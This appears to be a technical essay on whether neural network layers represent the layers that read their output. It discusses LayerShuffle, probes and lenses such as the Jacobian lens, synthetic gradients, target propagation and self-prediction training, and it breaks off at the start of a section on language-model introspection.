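In all these experiments, engineers trained the network first and then changed the layers that read a given layer's output. In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) made this change during training. They took vision transformers already trained to classify images and trained them further, putting the 12 layers in a new random order for every batch, so each layer had to work with whatever layers came before and after it.

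The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for two models. In the "with position" version, each layer also received its current place in the order as an input.

| Training | ViT, original order | ViT, random order | DeiT, original order | DeiT, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.6% | 0.13% | 81.2% | 0.12% |
| Random order | 75.2% | 62.8% | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| Random order, with position | 75.3% | 63.6% | 76.2% | 65.9% |

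An ordinary vision transformer loses nearly all its accuracy when all its layers are shuffled, although language models still work when two neighbouring layers are swapped. Random guessing among the vision transformer's 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. If the same design is trained with its layers in random order, it works in any order, but less accurately. Freiberger and colleagues think these models still do better in the original order because they first learned to use that order.

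Layers can be trained to encode their current position in their output. In a third version, an auxiliary loss rewarded each layer if a linear readout of its output gave that position, and the readout was right 99.99% of the time. This doesn't show that layers would encode their position without the auxiliary loss, but there is weaker evidence that they do. Without that loss, the outputs of one layer still fell into different regions depending on its position, though without sharp boundaries. Giving the layers their position hardly changed the accuracy, so either the information was already available to them or it was of little use.

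Encoding the position would identify the next reader only at position 12, which the output layer always follows. At position 5, for example, any of the seven layers that haven't run yet may come next. Traces of earlier layers in the stream, if there were any, could narrow down the possibilities, but at position 1 the chance of predicting the next layer correctly would be no better than one in eleven.

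This is close to the earlier example in which the reader multiplies by a hidden $k$ and the best message suits all the possible readers. Every possible pair of neighbours occurs in about one batch in 12, often enough that the layers could in principle have learned a separate response to each successor, but they had no advance information about which successor it would be. Freiberger and colleagues didn't test whether a layer's output depends on what comes next. A better test would give each layer the identity of its successor as an input and check whether accuracy improves.

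The layers did learn to adjust how much they write. After training in random order, a layer often added more to the part of the stream used for classification when the layer was near its original position, and less when it was far away. Freiberger and colleagues suggest that layers add less when their input is unfamiliar, so the residual stream carries that input forward almost unchanged. A layer can do this by responding to its input, without information about what will read its output.

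### Loose fit or repair

When a model keeps working without one of its layers, the other layers may not have depended on it much, or they may have depended on it and made up for its absence.

Later layers can compensate for a missing layer without detecting that it is missing. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 0 and should reach 1, and each of four layers adds half of the remaining distance. The stream goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. If an engineer skips the first layer, the other three bring it to 0.875. The first layer had contributed 0.5, but removing it lowers the final value by only 0.0625, because each remaining layer now adds twice as much as before. Swapping any two layers doesn't change the result.

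In this example the layers depend strongly on each other. Csordás and colleagues' measure would be 1 for every layer after the skipped one. Kim and Lim's normalized value would also be exactly 1 for groups of any size, within the range they found in several trained models. Their measure therefore doesn't distinguish layers that combine results into something new from layers that correct whatever error remains.

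Repair is an unlikely explanation for the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where later layers hardly changed what they wrote when an earlier layer was skipped. The looser reading fits better there. In the first half, later layers responded strongly, which could be repair or damage. An experimenter could test this by skipping a layer, holding everything that later layers write at its original value, and comparing the output with a run in which they respond freely. If the output is better when they respond, they are repairing the gap.

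Under either explanation, a layer gains little from modeling one particular later layer. If later layers hardly respond to a layer's output, it has little to predict. If they correct errors, its mistakes affect the final output less. In the four-layer example, an error of 0.1 in the first layer's output shrinks to 0.0125 by the end, and the sensitivity that backpropagation passes back to that layer shrinks by the same factor of eight.

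## What probes and lenses show about reading

Removing or replacing layers shows how much they depend on one another, but not what their activations represent. To find that out, researchers decode the activations, often with a probe. A probe on layer 10 could predict what layer 11 will do if layer 10 contained a model of layer 11, but a probe can often make the same prediction even when layer 10 contains no such model.

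### Why a successful probe proves little

In a feedforward network, the next layer computes $\sigma(Wz)$ from the representation $z$, with the same weights $W$ for every input. A probe with enough capacity can learn $W$ from examples and then predict the next layer's output perfectly. The probe is then a copy of the next layer, so any model of that layer is in the probe. The same holds for an MLP layer in a transformer, but not always for an attention layer, whose output also depends on earlier tokens.

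A linear probe can predict a neuron's output fairly well from the layer below, even if nothing in that layer represents the neuron. Suppose the neuron computes a weighted sum $x$ of that layer's activations and outputs $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The probe can compute $x$ too, but it can't reproduce the bend at zero. If $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the best straight line has a slope of 0.5 and still explains 73% of the variance in the neuron's output.

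The residual stream makes high probe scores even easier to get. If the stream has a variance of 100 and the next layer adds an unrelated output with a variance of 4, a probe that copies the current stream explains 96% of the variance in the stream after that layer, but it predicts nothing about what the layer adds, which is the part that matters here.

### Controls for probes

One way to check a probe is to train it on a control task that training did not prepare the network for, such as predicting a random label assigned to each word in the vocabulary. If the probe learns these labels as well as the real ones, its success reflects its own capacity. When the probe is used to look for a model of the next layer, the control task could be to predict a layer with random weights that was never part of the network.

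A higher score on the real layer could still come from fit alone. A trained reader often responds most to the directions in which the representation varies most, and a probe trained on limited data usually decodes those directions best.

Researchers can also limit the probe, for example to linear functions. That limit was enough in Wu and colleagues' sine task, but it isn't for the neuron above, because a linear function of $x$ already explains 73% of the variance. The other 27% is more informative. If a linear probe on the whole layer could predict it, the layer would already contain some of the result that the next layer computes.

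A network might not use information that can be decoded from it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether a model used such information by changing it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. They could decode the language's name about equally often whether the model had to answer a question about the language or just continue the text. In one Spanish passage, they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote Spanish.

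This kind of test is harder to interpret when the decoded information is a forecast of the next layer's response. In the single-neuron example, the probe and the neuron both read $x$, so removing $x$ would change the output even if nothing had used it as a forecast. If the forecast is already in the stream before layer 10 writes, a better test is to hide it from layer 10 and leave it in place for layer 11. A change in what layer 10 writes would show that layer 10 had been using the information, though perhaps only as a fact about the text rather than as a forecast.

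### A test with several readers

As long as the next layer stays the same, one activation can both represent a fact about the text and predict how that layer will respond. An experimenter could separate the two by changing the next layer while keeping the text the same.

The earlier example of a reader that multiplies by $k$ suggests an experiment. One reader has $k=1$ and another has $k=-1$. The experimenter freezes both and trains the layers below to work with either. A cue in the input identifies which reader will follow. The layer sends a single number, and the output should equal $x$. Freezing the readers prevents them from settling on a common convention, and allowing only one number prevents the layer from sending a separate version to each.

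A probe will almost certainly find the cue in the layer, because the cue is part of the input. What matters is whether the layer uses it to choose the message. If the layer multiplies $x$ by a stored value of $k$, changing that value should have these effects when $x=1$:

| Change to the stored $k$ | Message | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $k$ | 1 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sign reversed | $-k$ | −1 | 2 |

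This pattern would show that the layer encodes which reader comes next and adjusts its output accordingly. As a control, the experimenter could train a second network with the same cue but two identical readers, so the cue would be useless.

With only two readers, the layer could pass the test by learning one response for each cue. A harder version would use many values of $k$, give the value in the cue, and keep some values out of training. The correct message would then be $x/k$. If the layer sent the correct message to a reader whose $k$ was absent from training, it would be doing more than looking up a learned response.

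Two published experiments contain parts of this test. In LayerShuffle, Freiberger and colleagues varied the readers, but they gave each layer its position and not the identity of the next layer. Gurnee and colleagues kept the network and the text the same and changed the question before the text. One of their texts had lines of about 46 characters. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the part of the activations they decoded. When a question asked for the line length, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the text, and changing them from the forties to the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

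The model's activations depended on what a later step would need, and the model used them in that step. However, the question changed the task, not the readers' weights. The decoded activations represented the length of a line, not the reader that would use it.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A lens translates the activations of a middle layer into a ranked list of tokens. The simplest is the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers. It normalizes the middle layer's vector and applies the model's output matrix to get a score for every token. This works fairly well near the top of a model, but lower layers may represent the same concept in a different direction than later layers do. The tuned lens adds a linear map and a constant for each layer, which researchers train so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction.

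Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses the average effect of a layer's activations on the final ones. They run a text through the model, choose one entry of the final vector, and backpropagate to find how it changes with each entry of the stream at a lower layer. Doing this for every entry of the final vector gives a Jacobian. They include effects on the current token and all later ones, and average over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

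$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The readout replaces every layer above $\ell$ with one matrix, $J_\ell$. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

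Suppose the stream is a number $h$ that is positive half the time, and one later layer adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ to it. The result, $h + \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, changes at a rate of 2 when $h$ is positive and 1 when it is negative, so the table uses the average rate, 1.5. When $h$ is 2, the table gives 3, but the true result is 4. When $h$ is −1, it gives −1.5 instead of −1. The table describes what the later layer does on average, but it gives the wrong result for every input except zero.

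The lens can still reveal intermediate steps. When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the J-lens at middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, swaps like this produced the intended answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

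The lens has one such direction for each token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes it as $v=J_\ell^{\top}u$, where $u$ is the token's readout vector, and shows that a small step along $v$ raises the token's score more, on average, than a step of the same size in any other direction. The direction therefore summarises what all the later layers do with an activation.

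*U-Space* (2026), which applies the lens to uncertainty in language models, describes how researchers estimate this summary, $J_\ell$, by running texts through the frozen model and backpropagating. Layer $\ell$ doesn't compute $J_\ell$, and its activations don't need to contain it for the lens to work. When the lens shows "spider", the activation represents the animal in the prompt, while $J_\ell$ supplies the information that later layers tend to turn this direction into the word "spider".

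### Why regression skips ahead

The tuned lens tends to show the final answer where the J-lens shows an intermediate step. When the model had to identify Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way up the network, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens was the best of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network. This is the decodability problem again, since a method that predicts the later layers' result well may reveal little about what the current layer has computed.

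*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects reviews of this work that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In one of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the difference by comparing regression with Jacobians. Regression finds whatever tends to appear at the top of the network when a concept is present lower down, including everything that later layers compute from it. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change in an activation that is too small to set off that further processing.

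Suppose an activation $h$ is 1 in the 1% of texts that involve a spider and 0 in the rest. Later layers add $h$ to the score for "spider" and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h-0.5)$ to the score for "eight". Both scores rise by 1 in texts with a spider, so regressing either score on $h$ gives a slope of 1. The derivative of the "spider" score with respect to $h$ is 1 everywhere, but the derivative of the "eight" score is 0 when $h$ is 0 and 2 when $h$ is 1. The Jacobian averaged over all texts therefore gives "spider" a weight of 1 and "eight" a weight of 0.02.

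The result depends on how rare the concept is. If half the texts involved spiders, the average slope for "eight" would be 1, the same as in regression. The two methods also agree when activations follow a bell curve (Stein's lemma), as in the single-neuron example, where the best straight line and the average slope are both 0.5. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a relation of this kind to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout, and works out how they differ when activations don't follow a bell curve.

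The lenses also measure different things, because the J-lens includes effects on later tokens. Nanda points out that, in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token were only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the J-lens's measured advantage therefore came from including later tokens.

### One direction with many readers

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors they can build from a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations and has recognisable content only from about a third of the way up the network. But its directions connect with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do.

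In the middle layers, the next MLP responded up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens direction as to a random one. It responded about equally to random directions and to the directions in which single neurons write. Each MLP neuron's weights were also compared with a pool that contained equal numbers of J-lens directions and weights from neurons in adjacent layers. A J-lens direction was the closest match for about 15% of neurons in early layers and 60–65% in the middle layers.

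Part of the downstream result follows from how the lens works. Later layers turn the lens's directions into words, so the next MLP is likely to respond to them. The connections with neurons below are stronger evidence of a shared format, because $J_\ell$ doesn't include those neurons' weights. The weights affect $J_\ell$ only by changing the activations at which researchers calculate the slopes.

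Dehaene and colleagues compare this broad connectivity to the long-range connections that, in their theory of consciousness, let the brain share information among specialised processes. One difference they note is that the J-space has no dedicated neurons and uses the same units as everything else.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different computations can use the same direction. They swapped the directions for "France" and "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. They repeated this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way,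 or the lens may find the wrong directions for them.

### A coordination problem

Nanda suggests why such a format might develop. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before any later text shows which one will be relevant. Many other names can also produce "basketball", and many later computations may use it, so it is efficient for all of them to share one direction for "basketball".

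The computations that write a concept and those that read it can use any direction for it, as long as they agree. This is a coordination problem like the signalling games described earlier, but with many senders and receivers, only a few of which are active in any one text. Nanda hypothesizes that the output matrix helps them converge. Some computations use a concept just by outputting its word, so training may push the concept's direction slightly towards that word's output direction. Over many texts these pushes add up, while pushes in other directions tend to cancel.

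A small bias in each update would be enough. If 10,000 updates of length 1 each move a concept's direction by 0.1 towards the word's output direction, and otherwise in a random perpendicular direction, the movements towards the output direction add up to 1,000. The random movements mostly cancel and add up to only about 100, so the bias dominates the total.

Nanda acknowledges that the format could have developed in other ways. A concept that passes between only one pair of circuits might use its own direction. He doubts that concepts correspond one to one with tokens, since a model that splits numbers into digits may still have a single direction for twenty-two. He considers the averaging crude, so he expects the lens to miss some concepts and detect others that aren't there. Removing a J-lens direction may remove only part of a concept.

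He and two collaborators reproduced several findings in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts. *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* describes a more critical response from Erik Hoel, who reports that open models don't show the clear division into early, middle and late layers that Gurnee and colleagues describe. Hoel also objects that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

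### What a shared format leaves for a model of the reader

If many layers write and read a concept in the same direction, a layer doesn't have to model any particular reader. Suppose 50 circuits can produce "France" and 50 can use it. A separate convention for every pair would mean 2,500 conventions, whereas with a common direction, each of the 100 circuits only has to match that direction. A circuit can write "France" the same way whether a later one looks up the capital or the language. The later circuits select the information they use, as in Wu and colleagues' sine task.

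At least 90% of the variance in activations lies outside the J-space, and some of it may carry private communication between particular layers. But by the fixed-reader argument, private communication doesn't require a layer to model the layer that reads it either.

Modeling later computations could help a layer decide what to write, especially when space is limited. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of unrelated words, the J-lens showed only about six of the words it had read at any one time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. If the model can't keep everything in the shared format, what it should keep depends on what later layers will need.

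The experiment with line lengths shows that the model adjusts this choice to the question. A layer could do so by responding to the wording of the question, without representing the computation that will use the result. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space, so their results don't show whether the layer represents that computation.

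## Training a network to predict its own layers

Backpropagation gives a spare unit no credit for accurately predicting the next layer, so designers who want such a predictor have to give it its own loss. They must also decide whether training on that loss can change only the predictor or also the activations it predicts.

### Predicting the gradient

In ordinary training, a layer can't update its weights until every later layer has run and the error has travelled back down. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, removed this wait by attaching a small extra network, which I'll call a gradient module, to a layer's output. Training then has three steps:

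1. The layer computes its activations $h$ and sends them to the next layer and to the module.
2. The module predicts the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, and the layer immediately updates its weights using this "synthetic gradient".
3. When the true gradient arrives, the module adjusts its own weights to reduce the squared distance between its prediction and the true gradient.

The two-weight network shows what the module has to learn. With $h=wx$ as the early layer's output, the true gradient is

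$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=a(ah-y)=a^2h-ay.$$

A linear module that receives $h$ and the correct answer $y$ can match this exactly with the weights $a^2$ and $-a$. These are 0.25 and −0.5 for a reader of 0.5, and 2.25 and −1.5 for a reader of 1.5. Both readers gave a gradient of −0.375 in the earlier table, where $h$ was 0.5 and $y$ was 1, but at $h=1$ with the same $y$, the two modules predict −0.25 and 0.75. A module that is right for many values of $h$ has to contain a description of the reader in its weights.

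The module's output is also an activation that represents something the reader will do. But it isn't an explicit model as defined in the first section, because the network uses it only to change weights, not to choose the message, and engineers can discard the module after training.

If the module doesn't receive $y$, it can only predict the average gradient over the answers that go with $h$. Suppose $a$ and $h$ are both 0.5, and $y$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The true gradient is −0.375 or 0.625, so the best prediction is their average, 0.125. The module has to learn how likely each answer is as well as how the reader responds.

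With a module after every hidden layer, no layer has to wait for the true gradient. Each layer takes the synthetic gradient at its output, backpropagates it one step, and passes the result down as the target for the module below. This is called bootstrapping, because most modules learn from other modules' predictions. Jaderberg and colleagues found to their surprise that the errors didn't compound. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and measured these test errors:

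| Network | No gradient between layers | Backpropagation | Synthetic, without labels | Synthetic, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers | 9.3% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 21.4% | 1.8% | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 61.9% | 42.0% | 49.7% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 38.1% | 15.7% | 19.5% | 16.4% |

Labels helped most in the deeper networks. With labels, Jaderberg and colleagues trained networks of up to 21 layers on MNIST to an error of 2%, the same as with backpropagation.

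The predictions were poor. In six-layer networks with a single module, the cosine similarity between the synthetic and true gradients averaged only slightly above zero, yet the networks still learned to classify digits. But the predictions do have to depend on the current example. When Jaderberg and colleagues replaced the modules with a running average of past gradients, the six-layer network's error was 19.0%, hardly better than with no gradient at all. So a layer can learn well from a very rough model of the layers that read it, and good accuracy on the task doesn't show that the module predicts gradients well.

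In one experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues put this kind of prediction into the network's own objective. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time with the same weights, and engineers usually cut off backpropagation after a few steps to save computation. The experiment used a module to estimate the gradient from beyond the cut. On a task that required repeating a sequence several times, a network with a cut after three steps could handle episodes of 5 steps without the module and 33 with it. Training the network to also predict the module's output three steps later raised this to 59 steps. With cuts after two or five steps, the extra prediction made no difference on this task. It's unclear whether the benefit came from a forecast that the network used or just from a richer training signal.

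### What the approximation changes

Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017) studied networks that learn this way in *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*. A linear module can only predict gradients that are linear in $h$, so the layers below it train as if the loss were a quadratic function of their output, which it is in the two-weight network. In a classifier, the gradient can resemble a step function late in training, which a linear module can't reproduce. The approximation was best early in training and close to the output. With a module at every layer, it got worse towards the bottom.

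A bad module can also stop training too soon. In one example from Czarnecki and colleagues, the model $ax+b$ should output zero for the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the loss is the sum of the outputs' absolute values. The module has to predict the same gradient for every input. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, the true gradients at the four outputs are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The module's most accurate prediction is their average, zero, so the model stops changing even though its loss is 6. The researchers prove that training reaches a solution of the original problem if the module's error stays small enough relative to the true gradient.

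Networks with similar accuracy had quite different layers. In a 20-layer network trained on MNIST with backpropagation, the pattern of similarities between images was nearly final after nine layers. With a module between every two layers, there was no such point, and each layer contributed a little to the solution. With a single module in the middle, the layers below it also developed differently. Linear probes could still separate the training images perfectly after the first two hidden layers of that network, so its early layers had learned. How a layer gets information about the layers that read it therefore affects what it represents, even when accuracy is similar.

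Normally the module's prediction error changes only the module. Czarnecki and colleagues also let it change the layers below, so that both the main network and the module learn to improve the predictions. This made training much more stable, though the layers again had to wait for the true gradient. On simple classification problems, the lower layers could even learn from the module's prediction error alone, without the synthetic gradients. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that if a simple function of the activations predicts the gradient well, it can probably predict the loss and the correct answer too. In this case, the gradient becomes easier to predict because the activations contain more information about the task.

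### Predicting a target through an inverse

Backpropagation in effect gives each layer a target slightly better than its current output, as Ororbia and colleagues proved. Target propagation calculates the target differently. For each reader, it trains an approximate inverse, a second network that estimates the reader's input from its output. Training starts with a better value for the final output, then runs the inverses from the top down to find a target for every layer. It then adjusts each layer's weights to bring the layer's output closer to its target.

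In the two-weight network, if the reader is 0.5, its exact inverse multiplies by 2. If the output should be 1, the inverse gives the early layer a target of 2. Gradient descent would also settle on 2 after many steps if the reader stayed fixed.

Real readers often have no exact inverse. One that sets negative totals to zero gives the same output for −1 and −5, and no inverse can tell which it received. Suppose the learned inverse multiplies by 1.6 instead of 2. It would give the early layer a target of 1.6 even if the layer already sent 2 and the output was correct. Difference target propagation, a version from 2015, subtracts the inverse's own error:

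$$\hat h = h + g(\hat y)-g(y_{\text{now}}),$$

where $g$ is the inverse, $\hat y$ the desired output and $y_{\text{now}}$ the present one. If the layer sends 2, the target is now 2 + 1.6 − 1.6 = 2, so the layer stays where it is. If it sends 0.5, the target is 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.7, which is in the right direction but falls short.

The inverse is trained to model the next layer accurately, but like a gradient module, it is separate from the layer it helps train. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that with target propagation, a layer still has to wait for its target, because each target depends on the one above it. Like the gradient, the target arrives only after the layer has produced its output.

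### Predicting the network's own activations

Synthetic gradients and target propagation use prediction to train a network. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) instead asked what self-prediction does to a network. They took the idea from attention schema theory, which holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention. They hypothesized that a network trained to predict itself would become simpler, and so easier to predict.

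They gave image and text classifiers extra outputs that had to match the activations of a hidden layer. With $a$ for the $n$ activations and $\hat a$ for the predictions, the loss was

$$\mathcal L=w_cL_c+\frac{w_s}{n}\lVert\hat a-a\rVert^2,$$

where $L_c$ is the ordinary classification loss and the two weights set the balance between the tasks. The prediction runs in the opposite direction from a layer's forecast of its reader, because the output layer predicts the hidden layer from which it reads. Both $\hat a$ and $a$ depend on the network's weights, so training can lower the auxiliary loss by changing either one.

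| Task | Network | Weight on self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | One hidden layer of 64 to 512 neurons | 1 to 50 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-18 with an added hidden layer of 2,000 neurons | 0.5 to 2 |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | Word embeddings and a hidden layer of 128 neurons | 100 or 500 |

They trained each version ten times and measured its complexity in two ways, after removing the extra outputs so that all the networks had the same structure. The simpler measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a narrow spread means that more weights are near zero. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which reflects how many weights effectively matter near the trained solution. Suppose a network has two weights and the loss rises with the square of the distance from their best values. The region where the loss is within $\varepsilon$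 of its minimum is a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the RLCT is the exponent of $\varepsilon$, which is 1. If only one weight matters, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the RLCT is 0.5.

Self-prediction reduced both the spread of weights and the RLCT on all three tasks, except in a few MNIST networks. The RLCT generally fell further as the weight on self-prediction rose. The spread of weights followed this pattern less regularly, and not at all on CIFAR-10. Accuracy hardly changed on MNIST, didn't improve on CIFAR-10, and rose slightly on IMDB. The exceptional MNIST networks had 64 or 128 hidden neurons and a weight of 20 or 50 on self-prediction. They became much worse at recognising digits, and their RLCT values were anomalous because training hadn't reached a proper minimum.

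The RLCT values are estimates from random sampling around the trained weights. Premakumar and colleagues chose the sampling settings partly by judging loss curves by eye, and acknowledge that one standard check of the sampler gave low values, so the consistent direction of the effect is more convincing than its exact size.

### Self-modeling or smaller activations

The team also described the work in *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter suggested that the network could satisfy the auxiliary loss by always predicting zero while gradient descent made the activations very small. The network would then learn nothing about itself, and the auxiliary loss would be an indirect form of activation regularization, a known technique that penalises $\lVert a\rVert^2$. The commenter proposed training networks with that penalty and comparing their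 complexity.

A network with one hidden activation shows how this can happen. Let the activation be $w$ for an input of 1, and let the network predict it as $vw$. The self-prediction loss is $(1-v)^2w^2$, which is zero if the prediction is perfect ($v=1$) or if the activation vanishes ($w=0$). Under gradient flow on this loss alone, $w^2-(1-v)^2$ stays constant, for the same reason that $a^2-w^2$ did in the two-weight network. If $v$ starts at 0, training has these results:

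| Starting activation | Final activation | Final $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1 |

The loss goes to zero every time, but only the network that starts at 2 still has an activation to predict at the end. The network that starts at 0.5 has barely begun to learn the prediction when its activation vanishes. In a real classifier, the main task would keep useful activations from vanishing, though they could still shrink.

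The team replied that self-prediction is more complicated than a penalty on size. If the prediction is linear, with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the auxiliary loss is

$$\lVert Wa+b-a\rVert^2=\lVert Ea+b\rVert^2,\qquad E=W-I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged. The gradient on $W$ depends on how the activations vary together across examples. The team concluded that the network has to predict changing patterns and can't just restrict their size. They agreed that the proposed comparison was a good idea and said they would add it to their plans.

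This reply covers only the gradient on the prediction weights. The same loss also has a gradient on the activations, and that gradient shrinks them in any direction that $E$ doesn't remove. If $W$ starts close to zero, $E$ is close to $-I$ and the auxiliary loss is almost exactly $\lVert a\rVert^2$. The two methods would therefore do nearly the same thing early in training. They differ more as $W$ improves, but by then the network may already have become simpler.

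Even a low prediction error wouldn't show that a network predicts itself well, because the error depends on the scale of the activations. Like the rescaling in the first section, dividing the activations by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. It also divides the squared self-prediction error by 100, although the network predicts itself no better. A fairer measure would be the share of the activations' variance that the prediction explains. Premakumar and colleagues don't report how accurately their networks predicted themselves, as a later commenter noted.

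The narrower weights don't show whether the activations shrank either. They seem to count against shrinkage, because a network with smaller activations needs larger output weights to produce the same scores. But smaller activations also give the output weights smaller gradients, so these weights could stay small because they grow more slowly.

The network can also solve the task without shrinkage, by copying the activations, since the output layer receives the same activations it has to predict. Another commenter pointed out that this shouldn't harm classification, because the class scores have their own weights. The team had found that $W$ moved towards the identity matrix without reaching it, and attributed this to local optima and the balance between the two tasks. A simpler explanation is that the loss doesn't constrain $W$ in directions the activations never take. For instance, if a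 hidden neuron is always inactive, the weights applied to it can have any value without affecting the prediction. $W$ could then differ a lot from the identity even if the network copied every activation perfectly.

Both sides agree that the network learns to make itself easier to predict, but they disagree about whether it also acquires a model of itself. Premakumar and colleagues consider the added predictability a benefit, since a more predictable network might also cooperate better with others. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) repeats the idea that a network simplifies itself as it learns to predict itself, but only as a hypothesis. No independent group seems to have replicated the complexity results, and the comparison with activation regularization would be the most useful next experiment.

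### Language models that predict their next state

A language model can lower a self-prediction loss in the same two ways. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) considers the extreme case in which the model's final activations are the same at every token. The model can then predict its later activations with zero error, however far ahead. But it can no longer use the preceding text, so the best it can do is assign each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. In a text that alternates between A and B, for example, it would give each letter a probability of 50%, although the previous letter determines the next one.

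Hong shows that a model can predict the next token perfectly even if part of its state drifts at random, as long as the output matrix ignores that part. Nobody could then accurately predict the whole state, and the error from repeatedly applying the best prediction would grow in proportion to the number of steps.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with a method called NextLat. A small auxiliary network receives the model's final activations at one token, together with the next token, and predicts the final activations at that next token. It therefore predicts the same layer one token later, not a later layer. The model also keeps its ordinary next-token loss, which helps prevent collapse because a constant state would make that loss much worse.

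NextLat treats the true next state as a fixed target when it computes the gradient, a technique known as stop-gradient. The auxiliary loss can then change the prediction and the activations used to make it, but can't directly pull the target towards the prediction. Teoh and colleagues note that the next-token loss already protects against collapse, but they got better results with stop-gradient. The auxiliary loss still affects the target indirectly because the model uses the same weights at every token, so an update that makes the current state better to predict from also changes how the model will compute the next one.

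Teoh and colleagues report better results than with ordinary training on tasks that involve planning, reasoning and modeling an environment. The auxiliary network can also draft several tokens ahead for the full model to check at once, which made text generation up to 3.3 times faster. A draft is useful only if it predicts the full model's output fairly accurately, so this is better evidence of real self-prediction than Premakumar and colleagues' experiments provide.

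Other designs remove the model's influence on the target altogether. Teoh and colleagues describe drafting systems in which engineers freeze a finished language model and train a smaller one to predict the larger model's upper-layer activations. A frozen model can't become easier to predict, so any improvement in prediction must come from the predictor.

NextLat mostly adds information about the text to the main model. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both losses reach their ideal values, each final state becomes a belief state, a summary of the text so far that predicts the rest as well as the text itself does. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because attention lets the model look up earlier tokens. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026) uses the same loss and treats it as a regularizer "rather than as a separate reasoning mechanism".

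The auxiliary network learns to approximate what the layers that compute the next state do, and stores that approximation in its own weights, much as a probe can contain a copy of the layer it predicts. The belief state therefore doesn't have to describe those layers. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which also trains a model with NextLat, discards the auxiliary network and its approximation after training.

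## What language models' reports about themselves add

Language models can describe their own processing. They often make these descriptions up, but if a description depends on what is happening inside the model, some layers must carry information about the activity of others. That information would be relevant here if it were about later layers.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. A state is the set of activations on one input, and a mechanism is what a layer does with any input. A layer that modelled how the next layer reads it would represent a mechanism, but the best-known experiments on introspection test only for knowledge of states.

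### Injecting a concept

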